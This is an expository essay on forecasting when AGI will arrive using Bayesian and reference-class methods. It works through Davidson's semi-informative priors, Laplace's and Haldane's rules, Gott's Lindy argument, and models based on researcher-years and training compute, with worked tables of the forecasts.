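The forecast for 2036 falls by a factor of 24 from the top row of the table to the bottom. The failures have a much smaller effect, cutting the ten-year forecast by a factor of 2.2 in the top row and by less in every other. A commenter defending Davidson on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* likewise says that the result depends mostly on the first-trial probability and the reference classes behind it. The failures have narrowed the gap between the top and bottom rows, which differed by a factor of 51 in 1956, but at this pace the rows will not converge for a very long time.

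Two of the four classes give only upper bounds, so they can rule out 1/50 but can't support 1/300 over 1/3000. Any support for the values in the middle of the table has to come from the conjectures, which Davidson thinks barely resemble AGI, and from the list of scientific successes after a rough correction. He used no formula to combine the classes. He preferred the higher end of his range of 1/1000 to 1/100, and said that his single figure of 1/300 should "perhaps" be higher.

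Using a formula to combine the reference classes would still have required judgement, because the answer depends on the formula. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to 1/50 and 1/3,000. Averaging the two probabilities gives about 1/98 and a forecast of 5.6% for 2036. Averaging the values of N gives 1/1,525 and a forecast of 0.6%, while taking the geometric mean gives 1/387 and a forecast of 2.1%. Averaging the probabilities is the natural choice for someone who thinks that one of the two is right but doesn't know which. The failures should then shift weight from 1/50 towards 1/3,000. A later section gives the calculation.

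Disagreement between classes is also a reason to hold the starting chance less firmly by using fewer virtual successes, a connection Davidson credits to Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. But the previous section showed that halving the number of virtual successes makes little difference when the starting chance is 1/300, so the choice of class matters far more.

### The outside view and its critics

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called forecasting from reference classes taking the "outside view", as opposed to reasoning from the details of the case. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* he describes a team he joined in Israel to write a school curriculum on decision-making. The members expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curricula how similar groups had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years.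 The expert had estimated about two years despite knowing these figures. The team took eight years to finish.

AI has its own examples, including Simon's twenty-year prediction from 1965. People close to a project can see the steps they have planned but not the obstacles they haven't met, whereas the durations of past projects include time spent on unexpected obstacles. This is a good reason to start from a reference class, but a weaker reason to keep the resulting estimate for AGI, which has no class of closely similar projects like the one the curriculum team had.

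Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects reference classes for the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AGI, and notes that some people consider such classes the best starting point for a forecast even when they feel unintuitive. He also thinks that superhuman AGI is "in a real sense unprecedented", which largely explains why nobody had collected these classes before. This isn't a decisive objection to using reference classes, since every first success is unprecedented if described narrowly enough. Nobody had flown a powered aeroplane before the Wright brothers, but their project still belonged to the class of mechanical inventions. The main concern is that some of the features that make AGI unusual, such as its ability to assist in its own development, might also affect how long it takes to develop.

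The most damaging charge is that people choose the class that suits them. A sceptic can group AGI with immortality and teleportation and get 0.07%, while an enthusiast can compare it to nuclear power, which took 21 years from 1930 to the first power plant, and get 9.9%. Both can claim to take the outside view, and the arithmetic makes each conclusion look objective.

Davidson replies in the *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), that he deliberately mixed classes that suggest high probabilities with ones that suggest low probabilities. Mixing prevents the crudest abuse, but it doesn't make the result neutral, because whoever decides which classes count as high and low also decides where the middle falls. If Davidson had included the ancient ambitions and left out the conjectures, his selection would have looked just as balanced, but its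 centre would have been lower.

A better safeguard is to fix the list of classes, and the rule for admitting cases to each, before calculating any forecasts. A forecaster who includes nuclear fission as an attempt to get energy from atomic nuclei should then have to include fusion, which hasn't produced commercial electricity. This makes it harder to choose cases by their outcomes, though the forecaster still has to choose the weights.

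Someone who forecasts from the details of AI research instead of a reference class still has to decide which details matter and how often similar signs have come before a success. That second judgement itself relies on a reference class. Naming the class lets critics ask for the missing failures, as they can with the list of 11 achievements. Davidson accepts that other people could reasonably differ from his figures by at least a factor of three in either direction. A factor of three around 1/300 gives a range of 1/900 to 1/100, which puts the forecast for 2036 between 1.0% and 5.6%.

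## Modelling a chance that changes with time and effort

Nearly every forecast so far has assumed the same underlying chance of producing AGI in 1957 as in 2026, although far more people were working on it in 2026, with far better computers. To drop that assumption, a forecaster has to separate the real chance of success in a given year from their own estimate of it. The real chance changes when researchers, money or computers change, while the estimate can change just because another year passes without success. Seventy failures can lower, raise or not change the estimate for the next year, depending on whether and how the real chance changes over time.

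### A constant rate, known and unknown

Failures don't change the forecast if the forecaster already knows the hazard rate and knows that it is constant. A radioactive atom with a 1% chance of decaying in any year still has a 1% chance after surviving for 70 years. If a forecaster knew that AGI had a 1 in 300 chance of arriving each year, the forecast for the next ten years would be 3.3% in 1956, in 2026 and in 3000. Davidson rejects this model because it would give the same forecast after 10,000 years of failure, when any sensible forecaster would have stopped trusting the 1 in 300 figure.

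Suppose instead that the rate is constant but unknown. The calculation is simplest in continuous time, which avoids dividing the record into trials. Let λ be the hazard rate per year, so that the chance of T years without success is e^(−λT). A convenient prior for λ is the gamma distribution, which gives each possible rate a weight proportional to

λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ)

The forecaster chooses a and b, and the average rate under this prior is a/b. By Bayes' rule, T years of failure multiply each weight by e^(−λT), which gives

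λ^(a − 1) × e^(−(b + T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with b + T in place of b. Its average, and therefore the hazard rate that the forecaster should use after T years, is

a/(b + T)

The estimate falls with every year of failure, although every rate in the mixture is constant. The chance of no success in the next t years is

((b + T)/(b + T + t))^a

These formulas are the continuous version of the beta model. The number a corresponds to the virtual successes, and b is the virtual years of waiting. With a = 1 and b = 300, the rate was 1/300 a year in 1956 and is 1/370 now. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/380, or 2.6%, as before.

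*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) illustrates this kind of fall with a radioactive isotope whose half-life nobody knows. The longer a sample lasts, the longer we should expect it to go on lasting, but "the change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." Likewise, a forecaster can lower the estimate for AGI every year without believing that the problem is getting harder.

The same mathematics applies to a mixed population, such as the earlier 1,000 research goals, where the success rate fell as researchers used up the easy ones. A falling rate in the data is therefore poor evidence that any single case is changing. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandoned an earlier hypothesis that AI agents fail at a constant rate as they work through a task, and concluded that the rate probably declines. One possible reason is that agents suited to their tasks make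 up a growing share of those still working, but an individual agent could also be improving as it works.

The real chance can fall too. If researchers try their most promising ideas first, each failure leaves a worse set of ideas for the next attempt. This would justify cutting the estimate more steeply than the gamma formula does, but only if researchers are good at judging in advance which ideas are promising. The history of neural networks, which many researchers set aside in the 1970s, suggests they are not very good at it.

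### Forecasting from the length of the wait

If b is zero, the forecaster starts with no virtual years of waiting, and the chance of no success in the next t years becomes

(T/(T + t))^a

This is a Pareto distribution, also called a power law. Only the ratio of t to T matters, so success in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure is as likely as success in the next year after one year of failure. With a = 1, the median further wait always equals the wait so far, which for AGI is 70 years, and the chance of success within ten years is 12.5%, the same as under the time-invariant rule. With a = 1/2, the median further wait is 210 years and the ten-year chance is 6.5%. With a = 2, the median is 29 years and the chance is 23%.

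Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, proposed a Pareto distribution for the time until researchers have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI requires. They compared this stage to an aircraft taxiing before take-off. Davidson describes their distribution as one over the time until AGI itself, but AGI would come later. All these models give AGI a fair chance of arriving next year, even when everyone can see that it is further off. Predicting the earlier event avoids this weakness, because it is much easier to believe that a clear view of the remaining work could arrive without warning.

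Davidson objects that the Pareto distribution, like Laplace's rule, is far too optimistic near the start of the record. A positive b corrects this. As T grows far beyond b, the gamma formula approaches the Pareto one and the initial belief stops mattering. With b = 300, the 70-year record for AGI is still far too short for that.

The link between a long past and a long future is called the Lindy effect, after a New York delicatessen where comedians supposedly discussed how long their colleagues' careers would last. On this view, a book that has been in print for 40 years should last about another 40. Applied to AGI, it would mean that the longer the wait has already lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue.

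Richard Gott reached the same formula without a hazard rate. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, and he assumed that he had arrived at a random moment in its life. There was then an even chance that his visit fell in the middle half of its life, in which case the Wall would stand for about 2.7 to 24 more years (a third of its age to three times its age). It fell 20 years later, and Gott published the method in 1993. Applied to AGI, the method treats 2026 as a random moment in the wait that began in 1956. The wait will end by 2036 only if at least seven eighths of it has already passed. A random moment has a one in eight chance of falling that late, so the probability is again 12.5%.

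Ord reports that the method did well on the 44 Broadway plays running when Gott's paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within Gott's 95% range. About 94% of 313 world leaders also left office within their ranges, assuming that none of those still in power would stay past the age of 100. These ranges are very wide, though, running from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. For AGI, that means between 1.8 and 2,730 more years.

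A forecasting method can also be well calibrated and still be bad. In Ord's example, someone estimates, in each year of a person's life, that the person will live as many more years as they have already lived. Half of these estimates would be too low and half too high, but the method would give a five-year-old only five more years and a 90-year-old another 90. A table of human lifespans would give far better estimates. Davidson raises a similar objection to expecting a month-old building to stand for only one more month. The objection weakens as the wait grows longer relative to what people had reason to expect.

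Gott's other derivation starts from a prior that gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of total duration, then multiplies the weight on each duration by the chance of finding the thing at its present age. This gives the Pareto distribution with a = 1, but only for someone who knows nothing else about the thing, which excludes a forecaster who knows how long ambitious research projects tend to take. The assumption that we are observing at a random moment is also harder to defend for AGI than for the Wall. Gott went to Berlin for reasons unrelated to whether the Wall looked likely to fall, whereas many people are asking about AGI in 2026 because AI has improved so much.

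### A rising rate of unknown size

Ord shows that the estimated chance of success can fall even when the forecaster is sure that the real chance is rising, as long as the scale of the real chance is unknown. Suppose the real hazard rate is k × T^c, where c is a known power and k is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. After a long enough run of failures, the estimated rate is close to (c + 1)/T. Each failure is evidence that k is small, which lowers the estimate by more than the growth in T^c raises it.

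The exception is exponential growth. If the real rate multiplies by the same factor each year, its growth offsets the amount by which each further year of failure lowers the estimate, and the estimate settles at a constant level. The table applies this to the AGI record, counting T from 1956.

| How the real chance changes | Estimated hazard rate after T years | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
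| Constant | 1/T | 12.5% |
| In proportion to T | 2/T | 23% |
| In proportion to T² | 3/T | 33% |
| Grows by 11% a year | About 10% a year, whatever T is | 65% |

The forecasts are too high because this prior, like Laplace's, gives no initial reason to expect a long wait. The differences between the rows are more informative. All four forecasters have seen the same 70 failures and are unsure how hard AGI is, but their forecasts differ by a factor of five because they disagree about how quickly the chance has been growing.

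Ord adds that the decline continues indefinitely only if k could be arbitrarily close to zero. If a forecaster is certain that the constant rate is at least 1 in 1,000 a year, the estimate will level off at that rate.

### When options run out

Failures raise the chance that the next attempt will succeed when each one removes an option from a limited list. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) give an everyday example in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. You are looking for a letter by opening the eight drawers of your desk one by one. There is an 80% chance that your assistant put it in one of the drawers, each equally likely, and a 20% chance that it is somewhere else.

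Each drawer starts with a 10% chance. If the first i drawers are empty, their share of the probability has gone and the rest must be rescaled to add up to one. What remains is 1 − 0.1i, so the chance that the letter is in the next drawer is

0.1/(1 − 0.1i)

and the chance that it is in the desk at all is that figure multiplied by the 8 − i drawers still closed.

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the next drawer | Chance that it is in the desk |
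|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 11% | 78% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

After seven empty drawers, the letter is equally likely to be in the eighth drawer or in either of two "places" outside the desk, so the chance that it is in the eighth drawer is one in three. The searcher has good reason to be more hopeful about the next drawer but less hopeful about the search as a whole.

People find this hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students versions of the problem, some about the desk and some about waiting for a late bus that might have stopped running. Only 12 saw that the chance for the next step rises while the overall chance falls, and none of them gave a fully correct set of numbers. In two thirds of the answers, the student held one of the two chances constant. The desk problem became easier when the researchers drew ten drawers, two of them locked, so that students could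 see where else the letter might be. A third of a new group of 54 students then got it right, but none of them went on to solve the bus problem, which has the same structure.

The bus is the closer parallel to AGI. A forecaster in 1956 might have given AGI an 80% chance of arriving in the next 100 years, with every year equally likely, and a 20% chance of arriving later or never. The chance of AGI in the first ten years was then 8%. The 70 failures from 1957 to 2026 rule out years that held 56% of the probability, which leaves 44%. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is now 8/44, or 18%, while the chance of AGI by the end of 2056 has dropped from 80% to 55%. It is therefore consistent to conclude from this record that AGI is both less certain to arrive and more likely to arrive soon.

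The rise comes entirely from the deadline, which few people have a good reason to set in calendar years. A limited list of methods is a more plausible source of a deadline, since researchers can in principle work through it. But a failed AI project rarely rules out its method the way opening a drawer rules out that drawer. Suppose the searcher overlooks a letter half the time. After seven drawers, the chance that the letter is in the eighth is 15% instead of 33%, and there is still a 69% chance that it is somewhere in the desk, most likely in a drawer already searched. AI researchers have likewise returned to a method that failed earlier. The neural networks they built in the 1950s produced nothing like AGI, but the leading systems of 2026 are neural networks running on vastly better computers.

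### Goals with several steps

AGI may require several separate achievements, such as learning from few examples, planning over long periods and remembering what has happened. If so, success in the first year was almost impossible, and the chance must have risen at some point. Davidson models this by giving each achievement its own first-trial probability and record. The model assumes that the achievements are independent and that AGI arrives when all of them are complete.

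Take the central estimate, under which AGI had about a 25% chance of arriving in its first century. To keep that figure with two steps, each step needs a 50% chance of completion within the century, since half of a half is a quarter. With one virtual success, this means a first-trial probability of about 1/100 for each step. The chance that both are complete after T years is then

(T/(100 + T))²

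In the first year this chance is about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 300 for the one-step model. It rises to 17.0% by the end of 2026 and 19.8% by the end of 2036. Dividing that 2.8-point increase by the 83.0% chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026 gives a forecast of 3.4% for the following ten years.

The table gives Davidson's results as of the end of 2020 for three first-trial probabilities in the one-step model. All the results assume the chance of AGI in the first century that this model implies. The last column updates the central case.

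| Number of steps | Start at 1/50 | Start at 1/300 | Start at 1/1000 | Start at 1/300, updated to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Two | 14% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 15% | 6.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

Adding obstacles raises the forecast because the chance for the whole century stays fixed, so the probability removed from the early decades moves to later ones. Someone who thinks that many steps make AGI harder overall should first lower the chance for the century. With a low enough starting chance and 100 steps, the forecast for 2036 can become very small.

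Davidson also simulated a model in which the steps must be completed in order, with at most one per trial. It shows the same pattern, but stronger. With ten steps, the yearly chance stays below that of the one-step model for about 50 years and then rises above it. From then on, the two chances are within a factor of about two of each other.

This agreement depends on the forecaster in these models knowing only that AGI has not arrived. At least one step must be unfinished, but there may be only one left. Knowing how many steps remain would change the forecast a great deal. If Laplace's rule applies to each unfinished step, and researchers have been attempting each since 1956, one remaining step gives a 12.3% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, two give 1.5% and three give 0.2%. These chances are the same whether the original list had three steps or a thousand, because the steps are independent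 and success on some is no evidence about the others.

That assumption is hard to believe. Training large neural networks on a lot of data has worked for language, images and mathematics, and each success was some reason to expect the next. When steps share a method, completing several quickly should make a forecaster more optimistic about the others, and the penalty for each additional step should be much smaller than in these figures.

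The multi-step models are part of Davidson's answer to an objection that he discusses at length in his reply to a review of his study by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. The objection is that AI research is not a series of trials with a constant chance of success, because each stage builds on the last. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic. He gives the two replies described earlier, which are to start the count later and to treat the trials only as a device for producing a distribution. He also suggests that anyone troubled by the assumption convert their one-step model into a multi-step one, which changes the answer by less than a factor of two.

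This reply defends the forecast for 2036 fairly well, because the early decades are over and it now matters little that the model gave 1957 too high a chance. The reply is weaker against someone who thinks the chance is now climbing steeply. In all these models, the yearly chance rises, peaks and then slowly declines as failures accumulate. None of them allows yearly increases in research effort to keep raising it.

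### Counting researchers instead of years

Effort can enter the calculation directly if a trial is a quantity of work, such as a researcher-year (one person's work for one year), instead of a calendar year. If every researcher-year has the same unknown chance of success and the number of researchers grows exponentially, the chance per calendar year also grows exponentially, as in the last row of the earlier table on rising rates. But a forecaster who assumes this would be just as hopeful after 1,000 years of growing effort without success. Davidson tried this unit with Laplace's rule and got a 71% chance of AGI by 2036.

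He prefers to count each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. Going from 100 researcher-years to 101 is then one trial, and so is going from 100,000 to 101,000. This builds in diminishing returns, and he derives it from a standard economic model of research. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers. The model says that A grows at the rate

δ × L × A^φ

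where δ is a constant and φ (phi) describes how existing technology affects further progress. When φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. When it is negative, new ideas become harder to find. Economists generally put φ below 1, because in many fields the number of researchers has grown exponentially while technology has improved at a roughly steady rate.

If R is the total number of researcher-years so far, solving this equation with φ below 1 gives

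A = constant × R^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ)

A 1% increase in R therefore always produces the same percentage increase in A. With φ = 0.5, for example, m is 2 and technology improves by 2.01%. The last assumption is that every 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Davidson finds this plausible because nobody knows even roughly how much better the technology has to become, but no direct evidence supports it. Assuming instead that each *absolute* improvement has the same chance gives the 71% again.

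The next step is to convert the first-trial probability. The reference classes behind 1/300 were research fields that were themselves growing, so Davidson assumes that they grew at 4.3% a year, the average for the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. A calendar year at that pace is worth one of the old trials. For AI he uses about 11%, based mainly on the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over 20 years. A year of 11% growth is then worth

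ln 1.11/ln 1.043 = 2.5

ordinary years. The 64 years to the end of 2020 count as about 159 failed trials, and the 16 years from then to the end of 2036 count as about 40 new ones. With one virtual success, the forecast is

40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

compared with 4% for calendar years. Faster growth increases both the failures and the future opportunities, but when the first-trial probability is low the failures weigh little, so the opportunities win. Repeating the calculation at the end of 2026, with 174 failed trials and 25 to come, gives 5.0%, against 2.6% for calendar years.

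The growth rate is the weakest input. Davidson found estimates from 3% to 21% a year, which in his 2020 calculation gave forecasts from 3.2% to 11%. The number of papers is an imperfect measure of the number of researchers, and conference attendance, which produced the highest figure, includes many people who come to listen or recruit. The forecast also depends on how fast the fields in the reference classes grew. If they grew at 8.6% a year instead of 4.3%, AI's growth is less unusual and the forecast falls from 8% to 5.1%.

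The 11% growth also cannot continue forever. If the number of researchers stopped growing at the end of 2026 and stayed level, ten more years of work would still double the total, and the forecast would be 3.5%. After that, the trials would come more and more slowly, because adding 1% to a larger total takes longer.

Counting effort also makes the starting date more important, because a later start then discards more failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the updated forecast from 8.3% to 13%. With 1/300, the forecast rises only from 5.0% to 6.4%.

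### Counting training compute

The other measure of effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop a single system. He would have preferred to use the whole field's total, but that is harder to measure and predict.

His starting point is the computation that one dollar would buy in 1956. From then until 2020, the price of computation fell by a factor of 10^11. Spending on the largest system rose to about $4.6 million, the cost of training OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Together, these changes amount to about 17.7 tenfold increases. For the period from 2020 to 2036 he expected the price to fall by another factor of 100. His cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million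 by then, and his aggressive one was $100 billion. These allow for 3.3 and 6.3 further tenfold increases. (The heading over his aggressive results reads "$100 million", a slip for $100 billion.)

To turn these into trials comparable with years, he needed to know how much compute is equivalent to one researcher. He used an OpenAI study of ImageNet, an image-recognition test. Over seven years, better methods had cut the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 doublings. At 11% growth, total researcher-years doubled roughly once in that time. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. On this scale, a tenfold increase in compute is equivalent to about 11 calendar years.

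With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast for 2036 was 7% on the cautious spending assumption and 13% on the aggressive one. The exchange rate between compute and research affects the forecast about as much as spending does. If one doubling of compute were worth one doubling of research, the two forecasts would be 13% and 22%. If it took ten doublings of compute to match one doubling of research, they would be 4.4% and 8.1%. The ImageNet figure is weak evidence for choosing among these rates, because it comes from one task and leaves out research that made new abilities possible.

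Developers have used these allowances much faster than the 16-year horizon implied. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI trained its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 3.2 tenfold increases over GPT-3, which uses nearly all of the cautious allowance and half of the aggressive one. Companies seldom publish these figures, and the largest training run of 2026 may well have been bigger, so the table covers a range of sizes. Its last column gives the chance of AGI if developers use the rest of the aggressive allowance by the end of 2036 and a doubling of research is worth five doublings of compute.

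| Largest training run so far (operations) | Tenfold increases since GPT-3 | Cautious allowance used | Aggressive allowance used | Chance of AGI from the rest of the aggressive allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.5 | 76% | 40% | 7.4% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 3.2 | 98% | 51% | 6.0% |
| 10^27 | 3.5 | 107% | 56% | 5.4% |
| 10^28 | 4.5 | 137% | 72% | 3.5% |

The cautious forecast wrongly predicted that spending would grow slowly, and a forecaster who discovers this should replace that prediction. Updating the forecast mechanically would instead leave almost no trials before 2036 and give AGI almost no chance by then, as if progress were about to stop. If compute kept growing after Grok 4 as it did between GPT-3 and Grok 4, another ten years would bring about 6.4 more tenfold increases and the forecast would be 12%. If it grew only tenfold in that time, the forecast would be 2.0%. With trials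 of this kind, the AGI forecast depends largely on predictions of budgets and chip prices.

Davidson tried other ways to set the starting chance, using rough estimates of the computation in biology. One hypothesis gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in its first 30 years, which he puts at 10^24 operations. Grok 4's training used about 500 times that much, so training runs have already passed the 50% point under this hypothesis, and no system yet meets his definition of AGI.

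A more demanding hypothesis assumes a 50% chance of success by 10^41 operations, an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolution, and starts counting failures at 10^21. In 2020 this gave a 13% chance of general AI by 2036 on the cautious spending assumption and 22% on the aggressive one. After a run the size of Grok 4's, the compute remaining under the aggressive assumption gives about 11%. Davidson averaged several such approaches, weighting the two spending assumptions equally, and reached a central estimate in 2020 of 15% based on compute, nearly four times his estimate based on calendar years.

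Much of that increase depends on the claim that larger training runs drive progress. The measure doesn't count extra computation used when a finished model works on a problem, or thousands of smaller experiments that lead to a better method. If developers shift spending towards these, the count of trials will grow more slowly even while AI continues to improve.

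## Combining models and allowing for impossibility

Counting compute instead of calendar years nearly quadrupled Davidson's estimate for 2036, and no evidence settles which count is right. A forecaster can average the models' estimates, weighting each model by how plausible it seems. The weights have to change as failures accumulate, because those failures were much more likely under some models than others.

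### Updating the weights

This calculation again uses Bayes' rule, but applies it to whole models instead of values of p. The combined forecast is the average of the models' forecasts, using the updated weights.

Davidson works through an example with three models that differ only in their first-trial probability. Each model counts calendar years from 1956, uses one virtual success and starts with a weight of one third. The table shows the three models at the end of 2020, after 64 failures.

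| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures in a row | New weight | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

With each weight fixed at one third, the combined forecast is 9.5%, and nearly two thirds of that comes from the most optimistic model. With the new weights, the forecast is 5.4%, and a quarter of it comes from that model. By the end of 2026, the weights have moved slightly further, to 7.0%, 36% and 57%, and the forecast is 3.3%, compared with 5.9% under fixed weights.

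Updating matters most when one of the models made early success likely. When the only models were those starting from 1/100 and 1/1000, updating lowered the 2020 forecast only slightly, from 5.2% to 4.4%. The forecaster must set the initial weights without considering the failures, or they will be counted twice.

The same method applies to reference classes. Equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/50 and 1/3,000, the two ends of the range for scientific goals, become 30% and 70% after 70 failures, and the forecast for 2036 is 2.5%. Averaging the two probabilities into a single prior of about 1/98 gives 5.6% instead. Averaging removes the belief that AGI is either fairly easy or very hard, so the failures can no longer shift weight toward very hard.

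Models that start counting late avoid most of this correction. Davidson paired his calendar-year model with each of several others, giving both models in a pair half the weight. A compute model that counted from 1956, and treated a doubling of compute as worth a doubling of research, fell from 50% to 23% by 2020. The model based on the computation of evolution, which starts counting at 10^21 operations, rose to 55%. This is a correct use of Bayes' rule, because the earlier failures were certain under a model in which AGI was out of reach until recently. But those failures then can't reduce the model's weight, which depends almost entirely on the weight the forecaster first gave it.

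### Why fixed weights are inconsistent

Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind after working through examples with a red button. Suppose a coin toss determines how the button behaves. If the coin lands heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a pop, and if it lands tails, the chance is 1%. Before anyone presses the button, the chance of a pop on the first press is 40.5%. One silent press lowers the probability of heads from 50% to 17% and the chance of a pop on the next press to 14%. Someone with fixed weights would still say 40.5%, even after a thousand silent presses.

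Keeping the weights fixed also leads to contradictory probabilities, as a variation on the example shows. Alex gives equal weight to two theories. Under one, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and under the other, the button can't make a sound at all, so he must put the chance of permanent silence at 50%. But if he keeps his weights fixed, he gives every press a 25% chance of a sound, so his chance of three silent presses is 0.75^3, or 42%. Permanent silence can't be more likely than three silent presses, and a bookmaker could use the contradiction to sell Alex a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. If Alex updates his weights after each silent press, the chances of a sound on the three presses are 1/4, 1/6 and 1/10. Three silent presses then have a probability of 56%, which is consistent with his 50% chance of permanent silence.

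For the same reason, a forecaster who calculates the chance of success by 2036 one year at a time has to keep updating the models' weights after 2026, assuming that each year passes without success. Averaging the models' ten-year forecasts using the 2026 weights gives the same answer in one step.

### Allowing for impossibility

The beta models all imply that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. To allow for the alternative, Davidson adds a model in which no trial can ever succeed. That model gave the record a probability of 1, so its weight rises with every failure. If its initial weight is w, and the other model gave the record a probability of L, its new weight is

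w/(w + (1 − w) × L)

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, L is 299/369, or 0.81. An initial weight of 20% on impossibility rises to 0.2/0.848, or about 24%. The remaining 76% goes to a model in which AGI has a 2.6% chance of arriving by 2036, so the combined forecast is 2.0%. The next table repeats the calculation for other first-trial probabilities, keeping the 20% weight on impossibility in 1956.

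| First-trial probability | Weight on impossibility at the end of 2026 | AGI by 2036, ignoring impossibility | AGI by 2036, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 0.93% | 0.73% |
| 1/300 | 24% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 1/100 | 30% | 5.6% | 3.9% |
| 1/50 | 38% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| 1/20 | 54% | 10% | 4.7% |
| 1/10 | 69% | 11% | 3.5% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 95% | 12% | 0.7% |

A higher first-trial probability raises the final forecast only up to a point. The forecast peaks at just under 5%, when the first-trial probability is about 1/35. Above that it falls, because the failures are such strong evidence against an optimistic model that most of its weight shifts to the hypothesis that success is impossible.

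Davidson considers the large shifts in the lower rows implausible and a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20. But if they look implausible because human brains show that general intelligence can exist, it would be better to assign impossibility a probability below 20%. Human brains don't fully prove that AGI is possible, though, because its definition also requires a computer program to do the work at no greater cost.

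Adding a chance of impossibility can also count the same doubt twice. Suppose a forecaster chose a first-trial probability of 1/300 because they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving in its first century, and that 25% already allowed for AGI being impossible. If the forecaster then sets aside 20% for impossibility, the first-trial probability has to rise to 1/221 to keep the 25%. The forecast for 2036 is then 2.5%, almost the same as before.

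### Haldane's rule

In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule that gives impossibility far more weight, in order to explain why people trust general laws. Wagenmakers and colleagues use the example of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10^18, but Laplace's rule still gives a probability of zero that it always holds.

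Haldane's solution was to give half the initial weight to the law and half to Laplace's uniform prior. For AGI, the "law" is that every trial fails. Under this law, n failures have a probability of 1, while under Laplace's prior they have a probability of 1/(n + 1). The odds on the law therefore rise from 1:1 to (n + 1):1, and its weight becomes (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 70 failures, that is 71/72, or 98.6%.

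AGI can arrive in 2027 only if the law is false, which has a probability of 1/72, and Laplace's rule then gives it a 1/72 chance. The result is

1/72 × 1/72 = 1/5,184

or about 0.02%, compared with 1.4% under Laplace's rule alone. The chance by the end of 2036 is 0.17%, and the chance that AGI ever arrives is 1.4%. (Haldane's published formula leaves out a factor, probably through a misprint, and gives twice the correct figure for the next trial.)

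Both this forecast and the earlier forecast of 2.0% allow for impossibility, but they differ by a factor of twelve. The larger initial weight accounts for only a small part of the difference.

| Model if AGI is possible | 20% on impossibility | 50% on impossibility |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability of 1/300 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Laplace's rule | 0.7% | 0.17% |

Most of the gap comes from the choice of model to compare with impossibility. Seventy failures are 71 times as likely if AGI is impossible as they are under Laplace's rule, but only 1.23 times as likely as they are with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Wagenmakers and colleagues' general version of Haldane's rule covers both cases because it allows the comparison model's prior to have more than one virtual failure. With 299 virtual failures, the comparison model is exactly Davidson's.

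Haldane's 0.02% is therefore poor evidence that AGI is impossible. It shows only that impossibility fits the record of failures better than a model in which AGI had an even chance of arriving in 1957, which hardly anyone believed. The same caution applies to any average in which the only alternative to impossibility is a very optimistic model.

Leaving out a model can change the forecast just as much. Suppose the forecaster lowers the probability of impossibility from 20% to 15% and gives the other 5% to the view that AGI could not be built before 2027 but has a 10% chance in each year from then on. The 70 failures had a probability of 1 under both views, so the record can't be used to favor one over the other. The forecast for 2036 rises from 2.0% to 5.9%.

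### Davidson's combined estimate

Davidson's final estimate, made in 2021, combines the models based on calendar years, researchers and compute with a model in which AGI is impossible. He gives low, central and high versions.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
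| Initial weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on a late starting date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| AGI by the end of 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by the end of 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He set the weights by intuition. In the central version, the evolution model accounts for half of the weight on compute and all of the 15% on a late start. The other versions move several inputs in the same direction at once, so he calls both ends of the range, 1% and 18%, "quite extreme". He does not say how likely the range is to contain the right answer.

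The low estimate is low because its first-trial probability is low. Updating the weights barely changed it. The record of failures had a probability of 94% under its calendar-year model and 90% under its researcher model, so weights of 50%, 30% and 20% became about 50%, 29% and 21%.

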